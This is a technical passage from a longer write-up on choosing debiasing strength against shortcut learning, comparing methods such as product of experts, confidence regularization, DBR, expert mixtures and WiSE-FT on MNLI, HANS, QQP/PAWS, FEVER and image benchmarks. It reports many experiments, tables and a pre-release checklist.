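Some people choose the strength at the bend in the plotted curve, where further robustness starts to require larger losses of in-distribution accuracy. Different definitions of the bend can give different strengths, even though the method seems to avoid any judgment about q or costs.

*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) draws a straight line between the two ends of the curve and selects the point farthest from it. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) finds the move away from each point that gains the most on one objective per unit lost on another, and selects the point where this ratio is smallest. A related rule selects the point closest to an imaginary model with the best observed score on each measure.

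| Definition | Percentage points | Each axis scaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the line | γ = 2 | γ = 2 |
| Smallest worst trade-off ratio | γ = 3 | γ = 2 |
| Closest to the ideal | γ = 3 | γ = 2 |

The last two definitions depend on scale because HANS scores span 10.1 points and MNLI scores only 1.75. In percentage points, γ = 2 is 2.7 points from the ideal and γ = 3 is 1.75 points away. After scaling, γ = 2 is closer, at a distance of 0.42 compared with 1 for γ = 3.

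*Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest in Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective* (Mogami and Tanabe, 2026) studied this problem in optimisation more generally. In one example, the second objective had a scale ten times that of the first. The solution closest to the user's target was near (0, 5) on the raw axes and near (0.15, 3.5) after scaling. Of ten earlier studies it lists, four scale the axes. Rules based only on whether one point beats another on every objective gave the same result with or without scaling, which is an argument for setting a minimum on both accuracies.

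The line-based knee doesn't change when an axis is stretched, but it implies a value of q. Distance from a straight line is a weighted sum of the two accuracies, so the farthest point has the highest expected accuracy at the q where the two ends of the curve tie. If the ends are the baseline and γ = 3, that q is 15%. The implied q therefore depends on where the sweep ends. On the "other" questions in VQA-CP, it is 53% if the curve ends at λ = 4, the last setting that no other dominates, and 96% if it ends at λ = 12. Extending the curve to λ = 12 also moves the selected strength from λ = 3, which is barely ahead of λ = 2, to λ = 4. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) proposes leaving out practically irrelevant parts of such a curve, but someone must still decide which parts those are.

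Javaloy and colleagues avoid the choice of units by replacing each score with its rank among all candidates. They tested this on 2,148 language models, with average benchmark performance and carbon emissions as the measures. When both were given equal importance, their method selected a model in about the top 18% on each. One older method, which rescales the raw scores, selected GPT-2, which had very low emissions but ranked near the bottom on performance.

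Ranks are less suitable for a short sweep. With three non-dominated strengths and equal weights, the middle one always wins, however large the differences are. Adding several nearly identical strengths at one end of the sweep also changes the ranks and can change the choice. If the curve has many useful points, it may be better to show decision-makers a few contrasting ones. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) studies this approach formally.

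### Shortcuts that are unacceptable at any accuracy

A shortcut can be objectionable even if it keeps working. A hiring model that uses gender may agree well with past decisions because those decisions favoured men. Its high in-distribution accuracy then partly measures how well it reproduces the discrimination, and a low q is no reason to accept the shortcut. A shortcut can also produce correct answers that have no value. A model that recognises a collapsed lung by the tube doctors insert to treat it mainly finds patients doctors have already diagnosed.

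Here the use of the shortcut should be a constraint, not something to trade against accuracy:

maximise A(λ) subject to F(λ) ≤ δ

F(λ) is the share of predictions that change when someone alters only the shortcut, such as the name on a job application. δ is a small tolerance for measurement error. Counting changed predictions is stricter than comparing average accuracy, because changes that help some people and harm others can cancel out in the average.

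*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes how ignoring such priorities can leave solutions that no user would accept in the non-dominated set, such as a very small model with a large error. They stay in the set because no other solution beats them on their one good quality. The paper also discusses an alternative, lexicographic ordering, which compares candidates on the most important objective first. In a sweep, this means removing every strength that fails the limit on F before comparing accuracy.

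If no strength passes, the team needs another method or different data, or should not deploy the model. A model that passes may still be unfair. For example, a hiring model may ignore the applicant's name but infer gender from a school or a gap in employment, so the test has to cover likely substitutes for the name too. Whether a cue is unacceptable depends on the decision the model informs, since a patient's sex is medical evidence for some diagnoses. The people responsible for that decision have to settle which cues are unacceptable before the sweep.

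## Testing the chosen strength on other shortcuts and shifts

A strength chosen on one shifted test set can fail on another for two reasons. The debiased model may depend on a second shortcut that the selection data did not test. Or the new data may contain more or less of the targeted shortcut, so the same strength corrects too little or too much.

### Two shortcuts in MNLI

MNLI has at least two known shortcuts: cues in the hypothesis alone, such as negation words, and word overlap between the two sentences. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against each separately and then against both. The MNLI and hard-set scores below come from the mismatched development set.

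| Shortcut targeted | Method | MNLI | Hard set | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 84.53 | 77.55 | 61.88 |
| Hypothesis cues | Product of experts | 84.85 | 79.23 | 60.43 |
| Hypothesis cues | Debiased focal loss | 84.85 | 78.92 | 60.63 |
| Word overlap | Product of experts | 84.55 | 77.90 | 66.31 |
| Word overlap | Debiased focal loss | 84.30 | 77.66 | 69.26 |
| Both | Product of experts | 84.39 | 78.61 | 68.04 |
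| Both | Debiased focal loss | 84.49 | 78.36 | 69.10 |

Product of experts aimed at hypothesis cues beats the baseline on both MNLI and the hard set, so a team with only these two sets would probably choose it. On HANS, it scores 1.45 points below the baseline. The baseline's standard deviation there is 1.9 points, so the drop doesn't prove that the model relied more on word overlap, but the gain on the hard set clearly did not carry over. Targeting both shortcuts lowers the hard-set score by 0.6 points and raises the HANS score by 7.6.

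Adding a second bias-only model also changes the effect of a given strength. Joint debiased focal loss averages the bias-only models' scores for each label before turning them into probabilities. If one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two labels 0.05, while the second has no useful cue and gives every label one third, the correct label's combined probability is 0.68. At γ = 2, the example's weight is then 0.10, compared with 0.01 when the first model is used alone. Joint product of experts multiplies the probabilities instead, so an uninformative second model has no effect. However, two models that each give the correct label 0.9 and each of the other two labels 0.05 have a combined confidence of 0.994. If both models rely on the same evidence, the product counts it twice. The strength therefore needs a new sweep whenever a bias-only model is added.

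### Shortcuts that nobody targeted

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that standard tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, which does not show that it uses relevant features. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) examined this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* with six artificial tasks, three on pairs of number sequences and three on pairs of sentences. Each dataset contained two planted shortcuts, independent of each other and of the true rule. One was a particular word or number, and the other was an overlap between the two inputs, such as the same last number in both.

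They debiased BERT against only the word or number and left the overlap as a hidden shortcut. They measured reliance as the share of predictions that match the label a cue indicates, so 50% means no reliance and 100% means every prediction follows the cue. The table gives results for reweighting, before and after debiasing, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Reliance on targeted cue | Reliance on hidden cue | Accuracy with neither cue |
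|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers | 98.6 → 50.1 | 53.4 → 59.0 | 94.5 → 94.0 |
| Compare sums of five numbers | 97.8 → 49.9 | 60.6 → 90.4 | 83.0 → 80.1 |
| Test sums for certain divisors | 97.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 → 99.5 | 49.9 → 49.9 |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 90.2 → 48.6 | 75.0 → 99.9 | 67.6 → 67.1 |
| Evaluate "and" and "or" | 84.7 → 49.2 | 63.7 → 90.4 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Resolve pronouns by common sense | 92.4 → 47.4 | 72.7 → 100.0 | 50.2 → 51.1 |

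All six models would pass a test of the targeted cue alone, but none of them became much better at the task. On divisors and pronouns, the models came to rely almost entirely on the hidden cue. BERT could not learn either of these tasks, and its accuracy stayed near 50% even when the data contained no hidden cue, so debiasing could not have produced a useful model for them at any strength.

Product of experts gave broadly similar results. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden cue, but reliance fell slightly on three of the six tasks with confidence regularization, which trains the model to be less certain on examples that the shortcut solves. They did not vary the debiasing strength, and real shortcuts are rarely as clean as this cue. They found the same pattern with DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT.

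### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains the effect with a linear model in which each cue has a fixed weight, called its salience. The model's score for an example is the salience of the genuine cue, plus the saliences of shortcuts that point to the correct label, minus the saliences of those that point to the wrong one. The prediction is correct if the score is positive. Suppose the saliences are 2 for the genuine cue, 3 for the background and 2.5 for a watermark.

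| Misleading shortcuts | Score before debiasing | Score with background removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Watermark | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The model starts to misclassify images in which only the watermark is misleading, although it gives the watermark no more weight than before, because the background no longer outweighs it. The same mechanism may explain part of the increase that Ravichander and colleagues measured, since the hidden cue could decide few predictions as long as the targeted cue decided most of them.

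In this linear model, the lowest score always rises as debiasing removes more shortcuts, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall even when other groups get worse. An experiment with composited bird photographs showed the same pattern. The background matched the label in 95% of training images, and a watermark matched it in 90%.

| Shortcuts removed | Misleading background only | Misleading watermark only | Worst group |
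|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | not affected by design | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | not affected by design | 85.8 |
| Both | not affected by design | not affected by design | 98.2 |

The losses can be much larger with more shortcuts. In another image experiment, which had eight shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points in groups where only the other four were misleading.

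These experiments remove a shortcut completely, whereas a moderate debiasing strength removes only part of it. In simulations that edited half of the training examples instead of all, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. A lower strength may therefore reduce the side effect, but it also leaves more of the targeted shortcut in place.

#### Separate scores for each shortcut

Because worst-group accuracy can hide these losses, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, report a separate score for each shortcut. The task in their UrbanCars dataset is to classify cars as urban or country types. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label in 95% of training images. Both are misleading in only 0.25% of them. The researchers measure the gap between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy when only the background is misleading,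 when only the object is, and when both are. Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the last case. On this dataset, *Peel, Don't Whack* found that JTT closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

#### Methods for several shortcuts

Recent methods try to reduce several shortcuts together. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model with a penalty on confident mistakes. A second model then learns from the first with a random part of its attention masked, which discourages it from depending on one region of the input. On images with both background and watermark shortcuts, accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% with random backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with random watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. In-distribution accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

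The text results were more mixed. After training on QQP, accuracy on PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on true paraphrases fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. So a method aimed at several shortcuts can still reduce one kind of error while increasing another. The best amount of masking was 20% of positions for text and 10% for images.

Covering enough shortcuts may matter more than choosing the right ones. *Peel, Don't Whack* tested 12 kinds of automatic rewrites of MNLI sentences. Training on all 12 gave 64.7% on HANS. Three methods that first chose which rewrites to use gave 62.3% to 62.8%, and the baseline gave 59.0%.

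### More or less of the same shortcut

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained models on SNLI and tested them on 12 other inference datasets, choosing a separate strength for each on its development set. With BERT, debiased focal loss improved accuracy on ten of the datasets by 0.7 to 1.7 points, and product of experts improved it by 0.2 to 3.8 points. On the other two, both from MNLI, the changes ranged from 0.0 to −0.8 points. They expected no gain there because MNLI has much the same biases as SNLI. The lowest strength they tried with BERT was 0.4, so their procedure could not select ordinary training.

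These results support tuning the strength for each target, but they do not show that one strength works on all of them. Gains of less than a point are weak evidence, because the debiased models had seven chances to do well on each target and the baseline had one. The results also depend on the main model. On SciTail, a set of science questions, product of experts gained 3.8 points with BERT but lost 1.1 with the older InferSent encoder.

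#### Benchmarks and natural data

Debiasing benchmarks usually contain far stronger shortcuts than natural datasets do. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure this in two ways. The magnitude of a cue a is the divergence between the label distribution overall and the distribution among examples that contain the cue:

magnitude(a) = KL(P(y), P(y | a)) = Σ P(y) · log[P(y) / P(y | a)]

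The sum runs over the labels. With two equally common labels and natural logarithms, a cue that appears with one label 95% of the time has a magnitude of 0.83, and one that does so 60% of the time has a magnitude of 0.02. Prevalence is the share of examples that contain at least one cue whose magnitude exceeds a set threshold.

At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 100% in the benchmarks they examined. It was 8% in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 15% in COMPAS, a set of criminal risk scores. The benchmarks are extreme because every value of the shortcut feature predicts a label, as both backgrounds do in Waterbirds. In COCO, a skateboard suggests that the person is male, but the absence of one is almost no evidence of gender.

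Kuang and colleagues then varied the shortcut in two image datasets and compared ordinary training with Learning from Failure, which relies on a deliberately biased model. The table shows average accuracy on balanced test sets, with ordinary training first in each cell.

| Shortcut in the training data | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and present in every image | 53.4 / 64.6 | 35.4 / 39.0 |
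| Strong but present in few images | 89.8 / 63.3 | 65.1 / 54.1 |
| Weak and present in few images | 91.7 / 69.7 | 64.3 / 55.4 |
| None | 94.1 / 70.2 | 67.9 / 52.0 |

Debiasing helped only in the first row, which resembles the usual benchmarks. When few images contain the shortcut, the biased model learns the real task from the rest. It then has a low loss on the images without the shortcut, so the method gives them little weight even though they are the most useful for training.

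Kuang and colleagues reduce this problem by shuffling patches of the images shown to the biased model, which makes object shapes hard to learn but preserves cues such as colour. With no shortcut in the data, this raised accuracy to 93.2% on Colored MNIST but only to 57.3% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, over 10 points below ordinary training. On MNLI, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary training. A similar fix that shuffles words raised JTT's worst-group accuracy to 75.7%.

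All these methods rely on guesses about which examples contain a shortcut. Product of experts should be safer if the bias-only model's only input is one known cue, because the training signal then stays the same on examples without that cue. Even so, results on the usual benchmarks do little to predict how a given strength will perform on natural data.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* found that the benefit of debiasing depended on the correlation between cue and label, both for retinal scans and for an artificial digit dataset. On the digits, debiasing brought no substantial gain until the correlation exceeded 85%, and at 95% most methods gained about 5 to 10 points of AUC. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a similar threshold in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. A superficial cue in the prompt led them to run needless searches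 on maths problems when at least 80% of the training examples fit the cue, but the effect largely vanished at 70% and below. The paper leaves open whether the threshold holds for other cues.

### Measuring reliance directly

Accuracy on a new dataset cannot show whether a model has stopped using a particular shortcut. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice*, developed a direct measure for question answering on SQuAD. It works as follows:

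1. Write a program that scores each question on a suspected cue, such as the distance between the answer and the nearest question word in the paragraph.
2. Split the evaluation questions in two at a threshold on that score.
3. Measure exact-match accuracy on repeated random samples from each part.
4. Subtract the top of the weaker part's 95% range from the bottom of the stronger part's range. If the ranges overlap, the result is zero.

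The researchers search for the threshold that gives the largest gap. They also calculate the gap for human annotators, because one part may contain harder questions. For answer length, the human gap was 13.6 points and BERT's was 12.5, so there is no sign that BERT was taking a shortcut. For word distance, the human gap was 0.3 points and BERT's was 8.6.

They then debiased BERT against six cues, one at a time. Resampling repeats examples from the smaller part until both parts are the same size. In the table, the gap and the weaker part's accuracy are averages over the six models, with each model measured on the cue it was debiased against. The last column is the average change in F1 on three other question-answering datasets.

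| Method | Gap | Accuracy on weaker part | F1 on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.7 | 75.1 | baseline |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 74.4 | −0.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 2.3 | 71.6 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 76.1 | +2.3 |

Learned-mixin reduced the gap most but scored worst on other datasets, while confidence regularization barely changed the gap and scored best. A gain on a new dataset is therefore poor evidence that a model relies less on the shortcut. One reason is that other datasets contain the same shortcuts. RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model, had an average gap of 2.8 points across seven cues when trained on SQuAD and 9.0 when trained on TriviaQA.

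A smaller gap is not always an improvement. Learned-mixin cut the gap for answer length from 12.5 points to 0.9, far below the human gap. Accuracy on the weaker part rose by only 1.4 points, so most of the change came from worse performance on the easier questions. Reports should always give the gap alongside the accuracy on the weaker part.

Measuring every cue also reveals side effects. When Mikula and colleagues used learned-mixin against similarity between question and answer, the gap for that cue fell by 2.6 points, but the gaps for answer length and word distance rose by 3.0 and 2.2 points.

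Their results also show the risk of reusing a setting. They tuned both learned-mixin and confidence regularization on word distance, and each method then did best on that cue. Learned-mixin lost 1.3 points of F1 on other datasets when it targeted word distance, but 3.6 to 8.2 points when it targeted the other five cues. Learned-mixin's best entropy weight was 0.4 with their bias-only models, whereas Clark and colleagues had used 2.0 for Adversarial SQuAD.

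#### Editing the cue

Editing the cue within an example avoids confusing its effect with other differences, which can happen when comparing two sets of natural examples. *UNMASK* first checks whether a text classifier predicts the label associated with a cue too often on examples that contain the cue but have a different label. One language model then rewrites examples to remove the cue, and another checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the classifier then gives the associated label a significantly lower probability, it was using the cue.

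On MNLI, a reliance test confirmed that BERT used nine of ten suspected features, but that RoBERTa, trained on the same data, used only six. RoBERTa did not use the features associated with contradiction that BERT relied on. Results for one model are therefore weak evidence about another, and a team that changes the main model should repeat the test.

Measuring the change in the model's score detects shortcuts better than counting changed predictions. With the eight overlapping shortcuts in *Peel, Don't Whack*, altering one rarely changed a prediction because the others were enough to maintain it. A test based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one based on scores found all eight. Each edit to a shortcut also needs a control of the same kind, such as replacing one water background with another. The test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits when the controls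 were small pixel changes, but none when the controls were of the same kind as the edits.

Two easier measures are less conclusive. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues correlated the main model's loss on each example with the bias-only model's loss. Debiasing lowered the correlation, and the method with the lower correlation also did better on the matching shifted set. But hard examples can raise both losses, so some correlation may remain even in a model that ignores the shortcut. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to influence a prediction, are even less reliable. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, describe earlier work in which indistinguishable inputs received opposite importance scores.

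### A check before release

Before releasing a model, a team can compare the baseline, the chosen strength and the next lower strength on a panel of test sets that played no part in selection. A useful panel contains:

- the targeted shortcut in a new form, such as different sentence templates or another set of backgrounds;
- each other suspected shortcut made misleading on its own, and then together with the targeted one;
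- data in which the targeted shortcut is rare or absent, to detect overcorrection;
- recent natural cases from the places where the model will run.

The team should also measure the model's reliance on each known cue by editing that cue, and should inspect a sample of the model's errors because some cues will still be unknown. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test images cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, a weakness that tests of backgrounds and textures would not reveal.

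Researchers should fix the largest acceptable loss on each set in advance. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive even if the two models are equally good. When a set shows an unexpected loss, the first step is to train both models with more seeds and test them again. If the loss remains, the right response depends on where it appears.

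If the loss occurs where another shortcut is misleading, the team should add that shortcut to the debiasing term and sweep the strength again. Lowering the strength may shrink the loss, but the model will then rely more on the original shortcut. In the MNLI example, if the model scored poorly on HANS, the team would switch from debiasing hypothesis cues alone to joint debiasing.

If accuracy drops where the targeted shortcut is rare or absent, the strength is probably too high or the method gives too little weight to ordinary examples. If the next lower strength passes, it is the better choice. If every strength fails, the team should try another method or keep the baseline.

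If accuracy improves but reliance on the targeted shortcut does not fall, the gain comes from something else, as it probably did with confidence regularization on SQuAD. The model may still be worth releasing, but the team should not expect it to withstand a stronger form of the shortcut.

If the chosen strength hurts performance only on a shift that is rare in deployment, the team can use the break-even calculation to check whether that shift is common enough to change the choice. If it isn't, they can keep the strength, document the weakness and monitor how often such cases appear.

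Any set that changes the choice of strength becomes selection data, so the team should hold back at least one set from the panel and use it only once, after making that choice.

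## Methods that lower the cost or postpone the choice

Some debiasing methods try to keep the information in examples that a model can solve with the shortcut. If they succeed, in-distribution accuracy falls less and the choice of strength matters less. Other methods let a team change a setting after training, when it may know more about the cases the model will face.

### Confidence regularization

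Product of experts shrinks the gradient on examples that the bias-only model already solves. Utama and colleagues examined a model trained this way on MNLI and found that most of its in-distribution loss came from those examples. Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps these examples but teaches the model to be less confident about them. It has four steps:

1. Train a teacher the ordinary way, with the same architecture as the main model. It gives each label j a probability t_j.
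2. Train a bias-only model and record b_y, its probability for the correct label, as the example's bias weight.
3. Soften the teacher's probabilities with the formula s_j = t_j^(1 − b_y) / Σ_k t_k^(1 − b_y).
4. Train the main model to match these softened probabilities.

Suppose the correct label is entailment, and the teacher gives 0.90 to entailment, 0.08 to neutral and 0.02 to contradiction. The table shows the targets for the main model.

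| b_y | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The softening never changes the order of the labels. A main model that matched every target would therefore predict the same label as the teacher on every training example, which helps explain why in-distribution accuracy holds up. The main model also inherits the teacher's mistakes, because it is not trained directly on the correct labels.

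With a bias-only model for word overlap, confidence regularization raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% and left MNLI accuracy at 84.3%, averaged over five runs. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. About 3.3 points of confidence regularization's 8-point gain on HANS came from learning from a teacher, not from finding the shortcut, because the main model still reached 64.4% when Utama and colleagues trained it on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities.

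Confidence regularization has a less clear advantage over product of experts for cues in the hypothesis alone. It scored 84.6% on MNLI and 78.3% on the hard set, while product of experts scored 83.5% and 79.8%. Product of experts therefore has the higher expected accuracy if more than about 42% of examples are shifted.

### When the shortcut solves most of the training data

Confidence regularization did much worse on paraphrases. The table gives accuracy for BERT trained on QQP, where the shortcut is again word overlap.

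| Method | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |

Confidence regularization lost 3.4 points on QQP duplicates and still got four out of five PAWS non-duplicates wrong. Product of experts got half of the PAWS non-duplicates right but lost 7.6 points on QQP duplicates and 25.9 on PAWS duplicates.

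The likely reason is that the shortcut solves so many of the QQP training examples. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. If the teacher is 95% sure of the correct label, the softened target is 64% at b_y = 0.8 and 57% at b_y = 0.9. More than half of the QQP targets are therefore close to 50%, and a small error can change the predicted label. Confidence regularization also gives no extra weight to the few examples that contradict the shortcut, whereas under product of experts they dominate training.

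Accuracy improved when Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data and tested on the remaining 10,000. The baseline reached 71.6% and confidence regularization reached 77.1%. If about 31% of these pairs are paraphrases, always answering "not a duplicate" would score about 69%, so even the better result is modest.

### A strength fixed in the design

Utama and colleagues describe their method as needing no hyperparameters. This saves a sweep and avoids tuning on the test set, but the formula still contains a strength, which they fix at 1. The exponent could be written as 1 − κ · b_y, where κ = 0 gives the teacher's original probabilities and κ = 1 gives the published method. In the three-label example with b_y = 0.8, κ = 0.5 would give entailment a target of 0.75 instead of 0.48.

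Their experiments include both ends of this range:

| κ | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| 1 | 84.3 | 69.1 |

The two settings break even when 6% of cases are HANS-like, so κ = 1 is a good default for MNLI unless such cases are rarer than that. The QQP results give no reason to expect the same value to suit other datasets. The strength also depends on the bias-only model, because a more confident one softens the targets more.

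A later variant replaces the known shortcut features with a weak model and does have an adjustable setting, which its developers tuned on shifted test sets. In *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) reran this variant and chose the setting using only in-distribution data. It raised HANS accuracy from their baseline's 55.2% to 63.7%, with almost no change on MNLI. On the paraphrase task, it lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 90.5% on QQP and from 36.7% to 31.0% on PAWS.

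### Recent results on both accuracies

*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary loss on every example and adds a penalty with strength λ. It finds the three words that most influence a trained model's score for the correct label, then masks them in some examples. Masking is more likely when a small bias-only model can confidently predict the label from those words. The penalty is high when the main model's predictions for the original and masked versions differ.

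The table includes FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. Models can use phrases such as "did not" as a shortcut, because they often appear in refuted claims. The FEVER-Symmetric test sets are built so that these phrases no longer help.

| Training data; shifted set | Baseline | DBR |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI; HANS | 84.5 / 62.4 | 84.5 / 68.6 |
| FEVER; Symmetric v1 | 85.6 / 55.1 | 86.4 / 59.2 |
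| QQP; PAWS | 91.0 / 33.5 | 90.7 / 41.8 |

Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy first. Both accuracies rose on FEVER, but the paper does not report how much results varied between runs, so the 0.8-point in-distribution gain may be noise. It also does not explain how the researchers chose λ, which was 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and 3 for FEVER.

The masked words also may not all be shortcuts. The bias-only model predicted MNLI labels from three words with 97% accuracy, far above BERT's accuracy on whole sentences. The words probably reveal the label because the method selects them using the correct answer and a model already trained on those pairs. Masking them in every example lowered MNLI accuracy to 83.9% and HANS accuracy to 67.4%, which suggests that some of them are genuine evidence.

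*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) selects the training data instead of changing the loss. The method first trains a model with extra weight on the images with the lowest loss, which makes that model learn the shortcut. A second model learns what the first one misses. The method then keeps the images on which the first model does badly, fills the remaining places using the second model's losses, and trains an ordinary classifier on the selected images. It uses no group labels.

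The table compares ordinary class-balanced training on all the data with training on the selected 20%. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Dataset | All data | Selected 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 / 98.0 | 90.6 / 96.7 |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6 / 76.0 | 85.3 / 92.2 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 / 87.3 | 76.9 / 88.6 |
| UrbanCars, background shortcut only | 66.0 / 83.3 | 83.6 / 88.6 |

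Both measures rose on three of the four datasets, but average accuracy is not always in-distribution accuracy. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the digit in 99.5% of training images, so a model that relies on colour would score about 99% on similar data. The baseline scored only 76%, so the test set must contain many more mismatches. The UrbanCars test set probably does too. On Waterbirds, where the average does appear to follow the training distribution, average accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

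Fazla and Hashemi took their training settings from earlier studies and did no tuning or early stopping. They also fixed the selection settings in advance, with one exception for Colored MNIST. The user still has to choose how much data to keep, and this choice acts like the strength of a debiasing term. On Waterbirds, keeping 10% of the data instead of 20% raised worst-group accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points.

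### Combining experts after training

Honda and colleagues train one model with several operating points. A shared BERT encoder feeds 5 to 15 small classifiers, called experts, and a router weights the experts for each input. A penalty pushes the router to send different inputs to different experts, which is meant to make the experts rely on different cues.

After training, a team can keep the router's weights, weight every expert equally, or use a pessimistic rule that Honda and colleagues call argmin weighting. This rule finds the lowest probability that any expert gives to each label, then picks the label with the highest minimum. In the example below, the router's weights are 0.8 for the first expert and 0.1 for each of the others.

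| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Second expert | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Third expert | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Router's weights | **0.70** | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Equal weights | **0.45** | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Lowest probability | 0.10 | **0.15** | 0.05 |

The pessimistic rule chooses neutral because the second expert gives entailment a low probability, while no expert gives neutral less than 0.15. With only two labels, as in QQP, the rule picks the most confident expert's top label. If that expert gives one label 0.95, it gives the other 0.05, so the other label's minimum is at most 0.05.

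The results are averages over five runs, with in-distribution accuracy first.

| Combination | MNLI / HANS | QQP / PAWS | FEVER / Symmetric v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.4 / 55.2 | 91.5 / 36.7 | 86.7 / 58.5 |
| Router's weights | 84.4 / 59.4 | 91.4 / 34.9 | 87.0 / 58.9 |
| Equal weights | 83.0 / 63.6 | 89.1 / 47.0 | 87.6 / 62.2 |
| Pessimistic rule | 81.0 / 67.2 | 83.8 / 55.7 | 85.3 / 61.8 |

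On FEVER, equal weights improved both in-distribution and shifted accuracy, though the in-distribution gain is within the variation between runs. On MNLI and QQP, the two still conflict, but the team can postpone the decision. The pessimistic rule has the same overall accuracy as the router's weights when 30% of inputs are shifted on MNLI and 27% on QQP.

Honda and colleagues chose the number of experts and the penalty's strength using only in-distribution data. They minimised the sum of the ordinary loss and the penalty, so the selection did not simply favour the most accurate model. But such data cannot show which combination rule to use. With DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger language model, equal weights lowered HANS accuracy from 66.3% to 60.8%, while the pessimistic rule raised it to 74.4%. The standard deviations were 10.3 and 8.4 points respectively, so a team should test the particular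 model it plans to release.

### Interpolating between two models

Another way to obtain several operating points is to average the weights of two trained models. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did this with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify an image without further training by matching it to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning on ImageNet improves its ImageNet accuracy but often makes it less robust to other kinds of image, such as sketches. Their method, WiSE-FT, uses the weights

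θ = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_fine-tuned

where α is the fine-tuned model's share. Trying another α requires only a new evaluation. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and the average over five shifted test sets.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, α = 0 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| All layers fine-tuned, α = 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| All layers, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Last layer fine-tuned, α = 1 | 85.2 | 72.6 |
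| Last layer, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 |

When the researchers fine-tuned all layers, the halfway model beat the two models it was made from, both on ImageNet and under shift. When they fine-tuned only the last layer, it gained 3.3 points under shift but lost 1.5 on ImageNet.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, because it was close to the best value in a range of experiments. This default may not suit every model. For a different image model, they highlight α = 0.8, which gained 2.2 points under shift and stayed within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

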